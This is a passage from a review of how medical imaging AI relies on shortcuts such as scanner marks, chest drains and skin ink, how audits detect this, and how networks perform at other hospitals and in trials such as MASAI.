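The model flagged about the same share of fractures throughout, but it flagged more of the healthy patients when they resembled the fracture patients more closely in other ways. In the last row, it did no better than chance. An auditor who matched patients only on age and sex, often the only details in public collections, would have seen almost no sign of the problem in the AUC.

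The model was crude, which probably contributed to the result. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the output in ten numbers before fitting the fracture predictor. These steps could easily have erased a thin fracture line. The team repeated the matching test on a hip fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its patients all came from emergency departments, so their care varied less. The Adelaide records listed fewer details to match on, which makes the test easier to pass, but an AUC of 0.99 makes a hidden dependence on the scanner unlikely.

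A network that relies on patient details can mislead a doctor even when those details make it more accurate. If the network gives a high output partly because a patient has had a fall, a doctor who also knows about the fall may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model with the patient's details as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but a doctor could not tell which patients it affected.

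### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A network for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) exposed this fault by separating the X-rays with drains from those without and measuring performance in each group. They called the general problem hidden stratification, in which good average performance hides poor performance on a subgroup. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, differences in performance between subgroups can exceed 20%.

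Zech and colleagues pointed out that a network relying on drains could miss patients who arrive in an emergency department without a drain and still need a diagnosis.

Testing at a second hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there use chest drains too. The subgroup comparison does reveal it, but routine labels often leave out whether an X-ray shows a drain. The chest drain has since become a common test case. For example, a 2026 experiment used sparse autoencoders to study the problem inside a network.

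### Changing the image and measuring the output

Comparing groups of patients always leaves some doubt, because patients with drains may differ from the others in many ways. Changing the cue in a single image is a more direct test. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output for an image *x*, and *x*′ is a copy with only the cue changed, then *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) measures how much the output depends on the cue in that image. Anyone who can run the network can do this without access to its weights.

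Surgeons often outline a suspicious mole in violet ink before removing it. As DeGrave recounts, Winkler and colleagues (2019) ran a skin cancer network approved for sale in Europe on photographs of the same lesions before and after marking the skin, and found that its output depended partly on the ink. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that, for networks of this kind, markings moved several benign moles into a more suspicious category and significantly reduced specificity. The before-and-after design is strong because the lesion and the patient stay the same and the altered picture is a real photograph. However, it can't be used for most cues, such as chest drains, which researchers can't insert into healthy volunteers just to test a network.

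DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee had to edit the images instead when they studied networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many groups published such networks early in the pandemic, and the three researchers became suspicious when they saw where the training images came from. Often, all the COVID-19 cases came from one collection, made up largely of figures cropped from scientific papers, and all the other X-rays came from the NIH. Any visible difference between the collections would therefore predict the label perfectly.

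The team rebuilt a collection of this kind and trained ten network designs on it, including three that other groups had developed for COVID-19. Their main network had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays and 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. A second collection, with both kinds of X-ray drawn from a single region, seemed safer, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 on held-out X-rays to 0.70 elsewhere. In case the labels meant different things in the two collections, the researchers also tried counting as positive only those outside cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

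Saliency maps, which may not be accurate, highlighted several possible cues: the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. The marker had a very large effect on the output but did not determine it alone. For the negative X-ray, the final total *z* rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive X-ray, *z* fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of nearly 99%.

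Because an edit can disturb a network simply by making the image look odd, the team also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size between the two X-rays. Almost none changed the output as much as swapping the markers did. Repeating the comparison on 20 randomly selected X-rays gave the same result. Copying the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 cases, also raised the output.

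The researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which removed the text markers, and retrained the networks, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. They concluded that the images probably contained many interchangeable shortcuts, so a network deprived of one came to rely on others. Networks did better when trained on a third collection, in which positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period, even though it had only about a twentieth as many images as the second. Their AUC on outside X-rays was 0.80, up from 0.70, and they scored 0.79 on their own held-out set, so the held-out score was now a good estimate of performance on outside X-rays.

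Some of the remaining performance may have come from shortcuts. In both of the original collections, for example, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at either set of hospitals. A network that relied on sex would therefore keep part of its score when tested on X-rays from the other set. DeGrave and colleagues did not change the patient's sex in the images, so they showed only that this cue was available.

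These cases can't be used to estimate how often medical networks rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues deliberately chose training data in which they expected a severe fault, so finding it in all ten designs is weak evidence about networks trained on better data. Gale's fracture network passed the test that Badgeley's model failed. In the pneumonia study, performance clearly dropped in only three of five comparisons between home and outside hospitals. Researchers are also more likely to write up a fault than a check that found none. A reliable estimate would require running the same tests on a sample of networks in actual use.

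### Covering the part that matters

Testing a network by editing a marker requires somebody to suspect that the network relies on it. Masking depends less on a good guess, because it starts from what doctors know about the disease. Testers cover the part of the image that a diagnosis should depend on and check whether the network still answers correctly. If it does, it must be using something in the rest of the image, even if nobody knows what.

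In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They made five versions of each X-ray: the full image, two with the lungs masked out, and two with everything but the lungs masked out. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on every version.

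Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so those three facts do not explain the result. This experiment shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis, but not whether an ordinary network relies on it. Evidence about that comes from networks trained on full X-rays, which did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs for all five conditions.

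Some signs of disease remain visible when the lungs are removed from an image. An enlarged heart is still there, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the edge of a mask. To check how much legitimate evidence was left, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. Among 35 instances of disease in images with the lungs removed, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart, so there was little left that a doctor could use. The comparison is still imperfect because blacking out part of a chest X-ray makes it unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on full images. Poor results on lungs alone could partly reflect this strange appearance.

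The team also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, using 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from the share of the disc occupied by its central hollow, the cup. Masking parts of the photographs suggested that the networks relied on the disc, as they should. The AUC was 0.68 on full photographs and 0.78 with only the disc visible, but 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around it removed.

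In a further test, Sourget and colleagues changed the size of the masks for only one group of patients, either the healthy or those with glaucoma. The size of the whole disc is not a sign of glaucoma, yet the smallest enlargement brought the AUC of the network trained on discs alone to 1.0, so its output evidently depended on the size of the visible area. A network can therefore use the relevant region but rely on a feature unrelated to the disease. Neither masking nor a saliency map would reveal this, because both deal only with location.

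It is less clear how far this applies to a network trained on ordinary photographs. Cutting out the disc gives it a sharp outline that makes its size unusually obvious, and enlarging the mask also exposes a ring of surrounding retina. The concern is still reasonable. Doctors also sometimes mistake large discs for diseased ones, and disc size varies between populations, so a network with this fault could do worse for some groups of patients.

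### Images from a generator

Many cues, such as the colour of the light or a slight change in skin texture, cannot be cut out or covered. Researchers can instead use a second network to generate a counterfactual image, which shows what a real image might look like if something about it were different.

In his thesis, DeGrave describes an audit of five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that he carried out with dermatologists. For each classifier, the team trained a generator to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. They trained it to keep the picture realistic and change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which and described the differences in their own words, so the team didn't need to list possible cues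 beforehand.

For every classifier, the most frequently noted difference was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers usually associated dark lesions with melanoma, which is reassuring because dermatologists do too. Features of the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and a pink tint, also affected the outputs, and the same feature could make one classifier's output more malignant and another's more benign. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, which is a real risk factor, so it is debatable whether they count as a shortcut. A pink tint over the whole picture probably comes from lighting or camera settings.

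The audit led to a prediction that the team could test without the generator. If the dermatologists were right about the tint, shifting the colour of ordinary photographs should move the outputs in the directions they had noted. DeGrave and colleagues used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 images. When the images were pinker, the outputs of a classifier called DeepDerm became more benign, by as much as 0.17 on average, and those of Scanoma, one of the apps, became more malignant, as the audit had implied. A clinic with warm lighting could use this finding before testing any patients. It would not know how many diagnoses would change, because the audit recorded how often the dermatologists noticed a feature, which is a poor guide to how strongly the classifier depends on it.

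The method can also miss things. The generator is unlikely to alter the size of a lesion, because generators of this type have trouble with large changes of shape. The method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the photographs, such as stitches, and the dermatologists could describe only what they could see and name. In some malignant versions the surrounding skin was darker all over, so the classifier may have depended on skin tone or only on lighting. Experiments with brightness gave different results depending on how the team did them.

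A text-controlled generator lets researchers choose the change themselves. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add fluid around the lungs, and produces an X-ray of the same patient with that finding. Two radiology readers assessed 800 of the edited X-rays and judged 93% realistic. The requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight findings tested, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for small lung nodules, and the team dropped both.

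Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none, and recorded how existing networks' outputs changed for all the other findings. In every network they tested, an added finding changed the outputs for others. With ElixrB, it could move the X-ray up by 58 to 75 percentile points in the ranking for pneumonia or for fluid in the lungs. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its outputs for every other finding. They conclude that these networks use the presence of one disease as a shortcut to predicting another.

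Their own quality checks complicate this conclusion. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the X-rays to which the tool had added some other finding, and in 92% of those to which it had added fluid in the lungs. When a network's output for an enlarged heart goes up on such an image, the network may be right. The generator learned from real X-rays, in which very sick patients tend to have several things wrong at once, so it could easily reproduce the associations that the test is supposed to remove. This can't explain everything, since it is hard to see why adding fluid to the lungs should raise the output for a hernia. But the size of each effect is uncertain unless someone checks the edited images for the finding whose output changed.

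The team also used the edited X-rays for training. Their network had a higher AUC than a publicly available one trained only on real X-rays from the same NIH collection. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC was 0.90 versus 0.77 on NIH images, and 0.76 versus 0.70 on an outside collection. Part of the gain may come from other differences between the two networks. The new network also learned a misleading pattern from the edited X-rays. Each had only one added finding, so when one disease was present, the network tended to give outputs that were too low for a second.

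### Searching the network's summary of the image

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does not require altered images. It analyses embeddings, the lists of several hundred numbers into which a network condenses each image before producing its output. The software checks whether the embeddings contain information about an attribute such as the patient's sex beyond what the diagnosis would explain. It includes more than 20 methods for this, and the team compared 13 of them and counted how many flagged a problem.

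Three of the 13 methods raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in embeddings from one chest X-ray collection, and two or three did in another. Three or four detected race in the first collection, and two did in the second. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false alarms on the artificial data, but most results on the second collection would not have met that standard even with the three unreliable methods included. Within each network, every method also gave the same result for age as for race, which suggests that the yes-or-no thresholds are too coarse to distinguish the two.

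There is good evidence that the embeddings contain such information. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex almost perfectly from one network's embeddings. Cajas and colleagues say explicitly that detecting information this way does not establish that the network relies on it for a diagnosis. Men's and women's chests look different, so almost any detailed summary of a chest X-ray will reflect the patient's sex. Changing the image and measuring the output is the better test of reliance, and a search of the embeddings can help choose what to change.

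The software also depends largely on someone having recorded the attribute. It can search for traces of sex, age or race because the collections list them. The researchers had not thought to record the reversed black and white in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, and they found it by looking at the pictures.

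## Results at other hospitals and in routine care

Testing a finished network on new patients can reveal a fault nobody thought to look for, because any fault that matters for those patients will lower the network's score. Most of this evidence comes from stored scans at other hospitals, and less comes from networks in daily use, where the staff, cameras and internet connection affect the results. Randomised trials, in which patients are randomly assigned to get the network or not, give the most reliable answers, but few have been done.

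### Stored scans from other hospitals

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that tested networks both on data from the same source as their training data and on data from elsewhere. Of the 86 networks, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. Scores fell by at least 0.05 for 42 networks and by at least 0.10 for 21, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

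*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another review from 2022, covers 77 comparisons of the same kind. Performance fell by 6% on average, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less, but the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. From these figures alone, a hospital should expect a small loss but can't rule out a large one.

Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with larger losses in performance and found none. Their 86 networks dealt with many different diseases, and performance was measured in different ways, so they could easily have missed a real association. Still, a hospital can't yet tell from a network's published description whether its performance is likely to drop sharply.

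*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) is more alarming. It reports that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points on outside scans, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most cases. Both findings need qualifying because the review includes only six studies, and only four of them give sensitivity and specificity.

| Task | Sensitivity, own data | Sensitivity, outside data | Specificity, own data | Specificity, outside data |
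|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| Cancer behind the nose on MRI | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck fracture on CT | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

Only the fracture network lost much specificity, and two of the others gained some. Sensitivity on outside data was above 85% in two of the four cases. The fracture study used 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, and Suleman and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias because of how its researchers chose the patients. With only 50 patients without a fracture, the measured specificity of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 56% to 81%. That whole range is well below 94%, so the drop from 94% is probably real, but 24 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

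For COVID-19 and for the cancer behind the nose, sensitivity fell while specificity rose. We would expect this if the network's outputs were lower overall at the new hospital and the threshold stayed the same, and moving the threshold might largely fix it. The fracture network had a worse problem, because it raised many more false alarms without finding noticeably more fractures. In an emergency department where 20 in 1,000 scans show a fracture, a fall in specificity from 94% to 70% would increase false alarms from 59 to 294 per 1,000 scans.

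The patients in the outside fracture test were older, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine may have caused the network to make errors. They also suggest that networks trained on scans from several hospitals lose less performance at other hospitals. This is plausible, but they base it mainly on two studies, and Yu and colleagues found no such pattern among 14 times as many networks.

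According to Ridley, in *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported in 2021 that another program detected only a little over half of the neck fractures in a set of local CT scans. The same group had earlier found that a commercial program for detecting bleeding in the brain was less sensitive at their hospital than in published studies.

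### Flattering and missing results

Most networks in the research literature have never been tested on outside data. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, 31% of the studies included such a test (external validation), and over a third of those used public image collections instead of scans from another institution. The rate is much lower in other fields. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a September 2026 review, found external validation in two of 61 studies.

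Published studies may also be unrepresentative. Reviewers often check for this with a funnel plot, which compares each study's accuracy with its size. Chance should make some small studies report unusually high accuracy and others unusually low accuracy. If the low results are missing, someone probably decided not to publish them.

*Diagnostic Performance of Computed Tomography–Based Artificial Intelligence for Early Recurrence of Cholangiocarcinoma* covers networks that predict the return of bile-duct cancer from CT. It found strong signs of such a gap in the results from developers' own data (*p* < 0.001) and none in the results from outside data (*p* = 0.25). The combined AUC was 0.93 on developers' own data and 0.85 on outside data. *Artificial intelligence based on ultrasound for initial diagnosis of malignant ovarian cancer* reports the same pattern for ovarian cancer. However, *Imaging-Based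 AI for Predicting Lymphovascular Space Invasion in Cervical Cancer* found no significant gap in either set of results, and the AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

If developers mostly publish their luckier results from their own hospitals, the average home score is too high, and distribution shift explains less of the drop at other hospitals than the figures imply. But a team whose network did much worse at a second hospital has little reason to publish that result, so the published drops could also be too small. The funnel plots don't settle this, because fewer studies report results from other hospitals, which makes missing studies harder to detect.

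Outside tests also tend to be small, as Yu and colleagues point out. With 50 diseased scans, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so a test of that size is too small to distinguish a typical loss of performance from no loss. Yu and colleagues advise particular caution when a network does better on outside data than on data from the hospitals where it was developed. Some of the outside scans may have been in the training data, or the outside patients may have been unusually easy to diagnose.

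### What changes between one test and another

"Outside data" can mean several kinds of data, and a network can pass a test on one kind despite a fault that a test on another would expose. One example is the pneumonia network discussed earlier, which relies on signs of a portable X-ray machine.

| Test scans | A fault the test can expose | A fault it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same hospital | Reliance on a scanner or routine that the hospital has since changed | Reliance on a local routine that continues |
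| Patients at another hospital | Reliance on cues found only at the first hospital | Reliance on cues that both hospitals share, such as chest drains |
| Similar patients, different machine | Sensitivity to the look of one manufacturer's images | Poor performance on patients unlike those tested |
| Different patients, same machine | Confusion between the disease and conditions common in the new group | Reliance on that machine's marks or image settings |

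If the first hospital keeps using portable machines for its sickest patients, the network could pass a test on next year's scans from that hospital. It would do badly at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. It might pass at another hospital that also reserves them for very ill patients, and then only a comparison between machines would reveal that the network relies on the type of machine.

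Researchers rarely run more than one of these tests on the same network. An exception is *Application of symmetry evaluation to deep learning algorithm in detection of mastoiditis*, which describes a network that looks for infection in the bone behind the ear by comparing the left and right sides of an X-ray. Its AUC was 0.861 on later patients and 0.845 on patients from another place, a difference well within the margin of error. Its AUC was higher than that of a simpler network that used only one side by 0.046 on later patients, which is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.004), but by only 0.028 in the other place, which might be luck (*p* = 0.064). A developer who ran only the first test would have been more confident of the improvement than the second test justifies.

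Testing a network at another hospital changes almost everything at once, so it can reveal many kinds of fault but gives little evidence about their causes. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, distinguishes three possible causes: the network may rely on a shortcut, the new hospital may have a different mix of patients, or its doctors may assign labels differently. In the last case, the network may be behaving exactly as it did before, and retraining it to ignore shortcuts would not help. A test on a different scanner gives more evidence about the cause when staff scan the same patients on both machines, because the disease and the correct label then stay the same.

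### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Stored scans have usually been selected in some way, if only by someone deciding they were worth keeping. Google learned how much this matters when it took a network for diabetic retinopathy into clinics in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and the results could take ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the network was more than 90% accurate and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

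Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics. As a safeguard, the network rejected photographs below a certain quality, which made up more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each picture over the internet, and at one clinic with a slow connection the staff screened only ten patients in two hours.

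Testing accuracy on good photographs could not have revealed the refusals, because they were not diagnostic mistakes. Explaining the network's internals would not have helped much either, because the quality threshold was a known design choice and the missing information was about the clinics. A few hundred ordinary photographs from the nurses would have been enough to forecast the refusals. Google's team began planning remedies with local staff, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

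A larger study in Thailand had much more encouraging results for the diagnoses themselves. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The network made its diagnosis during the visit, and retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution. For sight-threatening disease, the network's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.024). Specificity was about 95% for both.

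These figures don't contradict the earlier findings. The study excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph. It also referred 2,412 patients, nearly a third, and this total combines those with disease, poor eyesight or unusable pictures. A network can match specialists on the pictures it accepts and still refer many people unnecessarily.

Google says that the system has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, and its licensing agreement in Thailand is meant to add about a million more over ten years. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) had American eye doctors regrade roughly 1% of the photographs from patients already screened at 45 sites in India. Hospitals could check other networks the same way, since only a small sample needs expert labels. The sample has to include patients whom the network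 cleared, because otherwise nobody would learn about the disease it missed.

Retinopathy screening is also one of the more advanced uses of medical AI. Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, judge it the closest of the eye applications to clinical readiness. But they say that deployment across different cameras is still at the research stage, and that benchmark scores don't yet establish readiness because external validation is weak and there are too few studies on current patients.

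### Recalls of authorised devices

A manufacturer may recall a product that fails after it goes on sale, and for software a recall can mean issuing a correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA to the agency's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). The most common cause manufacturers gave for these recalls was diagnostic or measurement errors.

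The 60 devices had 182 recall events, because the study counted each combination of a device and a recall number separately. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all devices that took the 510(k) route. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because most AI devices are recent, and a device that has been on sale for only 18 months can't have a recall in its fifth year. The study's estimate of time to first recall allows for this and is less dramatic, with 96.6% of devices free of recalls after one year and 91.8% after five.

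Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type and a few other factors. This could help a hospital choose a product, but newer evidence makes it less certain. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found recalls for 43, half of them within 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the plausible range for that ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. A spokesperson for the US health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers.

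Recall counts are a poor measure of how often networks fail on new patients. They include physical hazards and delays that have nothing to do with reading images, and some of the devices are whole scanners. They also leave out failures that nobody notices. A network that misses more tumours at a hospital with unfamiliar scanners produces no error message, and staff will find out only if they compare its outputs with later diagnoses. Ren and colleagues found that devices with reports of incorrect use tended to have more recalls, although this estimate is very uncertain too. If the association is real, it fits the experience in Thailand, where much of the trouble came from how the system and the clinic worked together.

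### Breast screening in routine use

Mammography has the best evidence of any imaging task, because screening programmes test many women and record which ones turn out to have cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* collects results from two national programmes. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without, and called back about the same share of women for further tests either way. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens.

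These are large studies of real care, and their results are in the same direction. But the women were not randomly assigned to AI-supported screening. The groups could have differed in their risk of cancer or in the radiologists who read their scans, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes to a programme. These factors could matter because the difference is small, at one extra cancer per 1,000 screens.

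### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial removed this doubt by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomised 105,934 women in the Swedish national programme between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) lists the sites as Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg, in southwest Sweden.

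The software was Transpara, a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those scored 10.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an early safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual method found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The figures for the whole trial were clearer. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the outcome the trial was designed to measure.

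| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no significant increase in false alarms. The percentage of time saved may be different.

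Finding more cancers does not always help the women screened, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram was judged normal. If the software helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

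In the MASAI trial, women screened with AI support had slightly fewer interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings) than women screened without it, roughly 82 compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the method narrowly met this standard. To have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction this small, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

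Some reports make the result sound stronger than this. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) leads with a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, based on 75 cases compared with 89. Two groups with identical risks would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

The higher sensitivity (*p* = 0.031) is better established, but it largely reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, well above the other group's 73.8%. Any harmless tumours among the extra ones would also raise this figure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer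 screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives some reason to think that most of them were not harmless. It notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit. The trial does not yet show whether fewer women die with AI support.

Even with these reservations, MASAI is good evidence that a black box can be useful. The researchers did not need to know how Transpara turns pixels into a score. Randomisation made the two groups similar in everything but the method of screening, including things nobody measured, so counting the cancers in each group was enough to compare the methods. If Transpara relies on a shortcut, the harm did not outweigh the benefits on average in these clinics. Sensitivity was also higher across age groups and levels of breast density, so Transpara does not seem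 to have failed in any of those subgroups.

### How far a trial result carries

The MASAI result applies to the software and radiologists working together. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the result cannot show what would happen if the software cleared women on its own. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to answering that question by applying several reading methods to the same women's mammograms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

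The usual way of reading mammograms also differs between countries. In Korea one radiologist reads each mammogram, and the AI-STREAM study there compared detection with and without AI. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.01 without. Averaging the three studies gives a detection ratio of 1.13, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 1.55, but the reviewers who calculated this figure advise against using it because the studies addressed different questions. A hospital that plans to use AI in a way none of the studies tested has no trial results to rely on.

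MASAI also does not settle how the same product will perform in a population with different scanners or a different background risk of cancer. The women in the trial came from four neighbouring sites, and half of them were under 54. Even at these sites, a rare fault could have gone unnoticed. If the software had failed completely on one mammogram in a thousand, it would have failed for about 53 women in the AI-supported group, and because cancer was so rare, probably none of them would have had it.

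Companies update their software faster than trials can test it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the company has since produced version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on stored mammograms from the Norwegian programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore have read more of the mammograms showing those cancers. The share of interval cancers given the top score was almost the same for both versions (44.5% and 45.0%).

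In this case the update looks like an improvement, and comparing versions on stored scans is far quicker than running another trial. But stored scans can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and another update could make things worse for some group of women. Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining MASAI and the publication of its main result. A hospital considering a new product today can't wait that long, and may not have enough labelled scans of its own for even a small test.

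## Estimating performance at a new hospital without labelled scans

A hospital that wants to test a network usually has plenty of scans but few verified diagnoses, because verifying one takes a specialist's time, a biopsy or months of follow-up. Several methods estimate how well the network would do on those scans without the diagnoses. They combine its outputs on the new scans with labelled scans from the source of its training data, and most treat the network as a black box.

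### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose two hospitals have identical scans, but their patients' true diagnoses differ. The network gives the same outputs at both, so a method that estimates accuracy using only the scans and outputs must give both hospitals the same estimate. If the network's accuracy differs between them, the estimate is wrong for at least one.

Realistic data can create this problem too. Suppose a network flags every chest X-ray with a cloudy patch and is right for 90% of patients at the hospital that supplied its training data. At a new hospital, nearly twice as many X-rays show a patch. The cause could be a pneumonia outbreak, or older patients who have more patches of every kind.

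| Per 1,000 patients | Training hospital | New hospital, outbreak | New hospital, older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a patch | 180 | 340 | 340 |
| Of these, patients with pneumonia | 90 | 270 | 170 |
| X-rays without a patch | 820 | 660 | 660 |
| Of these, patients with pneumonia | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 82% |

In the outbreak, more people have pneumonia but the disease looks the same, so 90% of people with pneumonia still have a patch. Statisticians call this label shift. With older patients, the number of patches has changed, but half the patients with a patch still have pneumonia, as at the training hospital. This is called covariate shift. The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so the hospital would need other information, such as its patients' ages or local pneumonia figures, to tell which shift has occurred.

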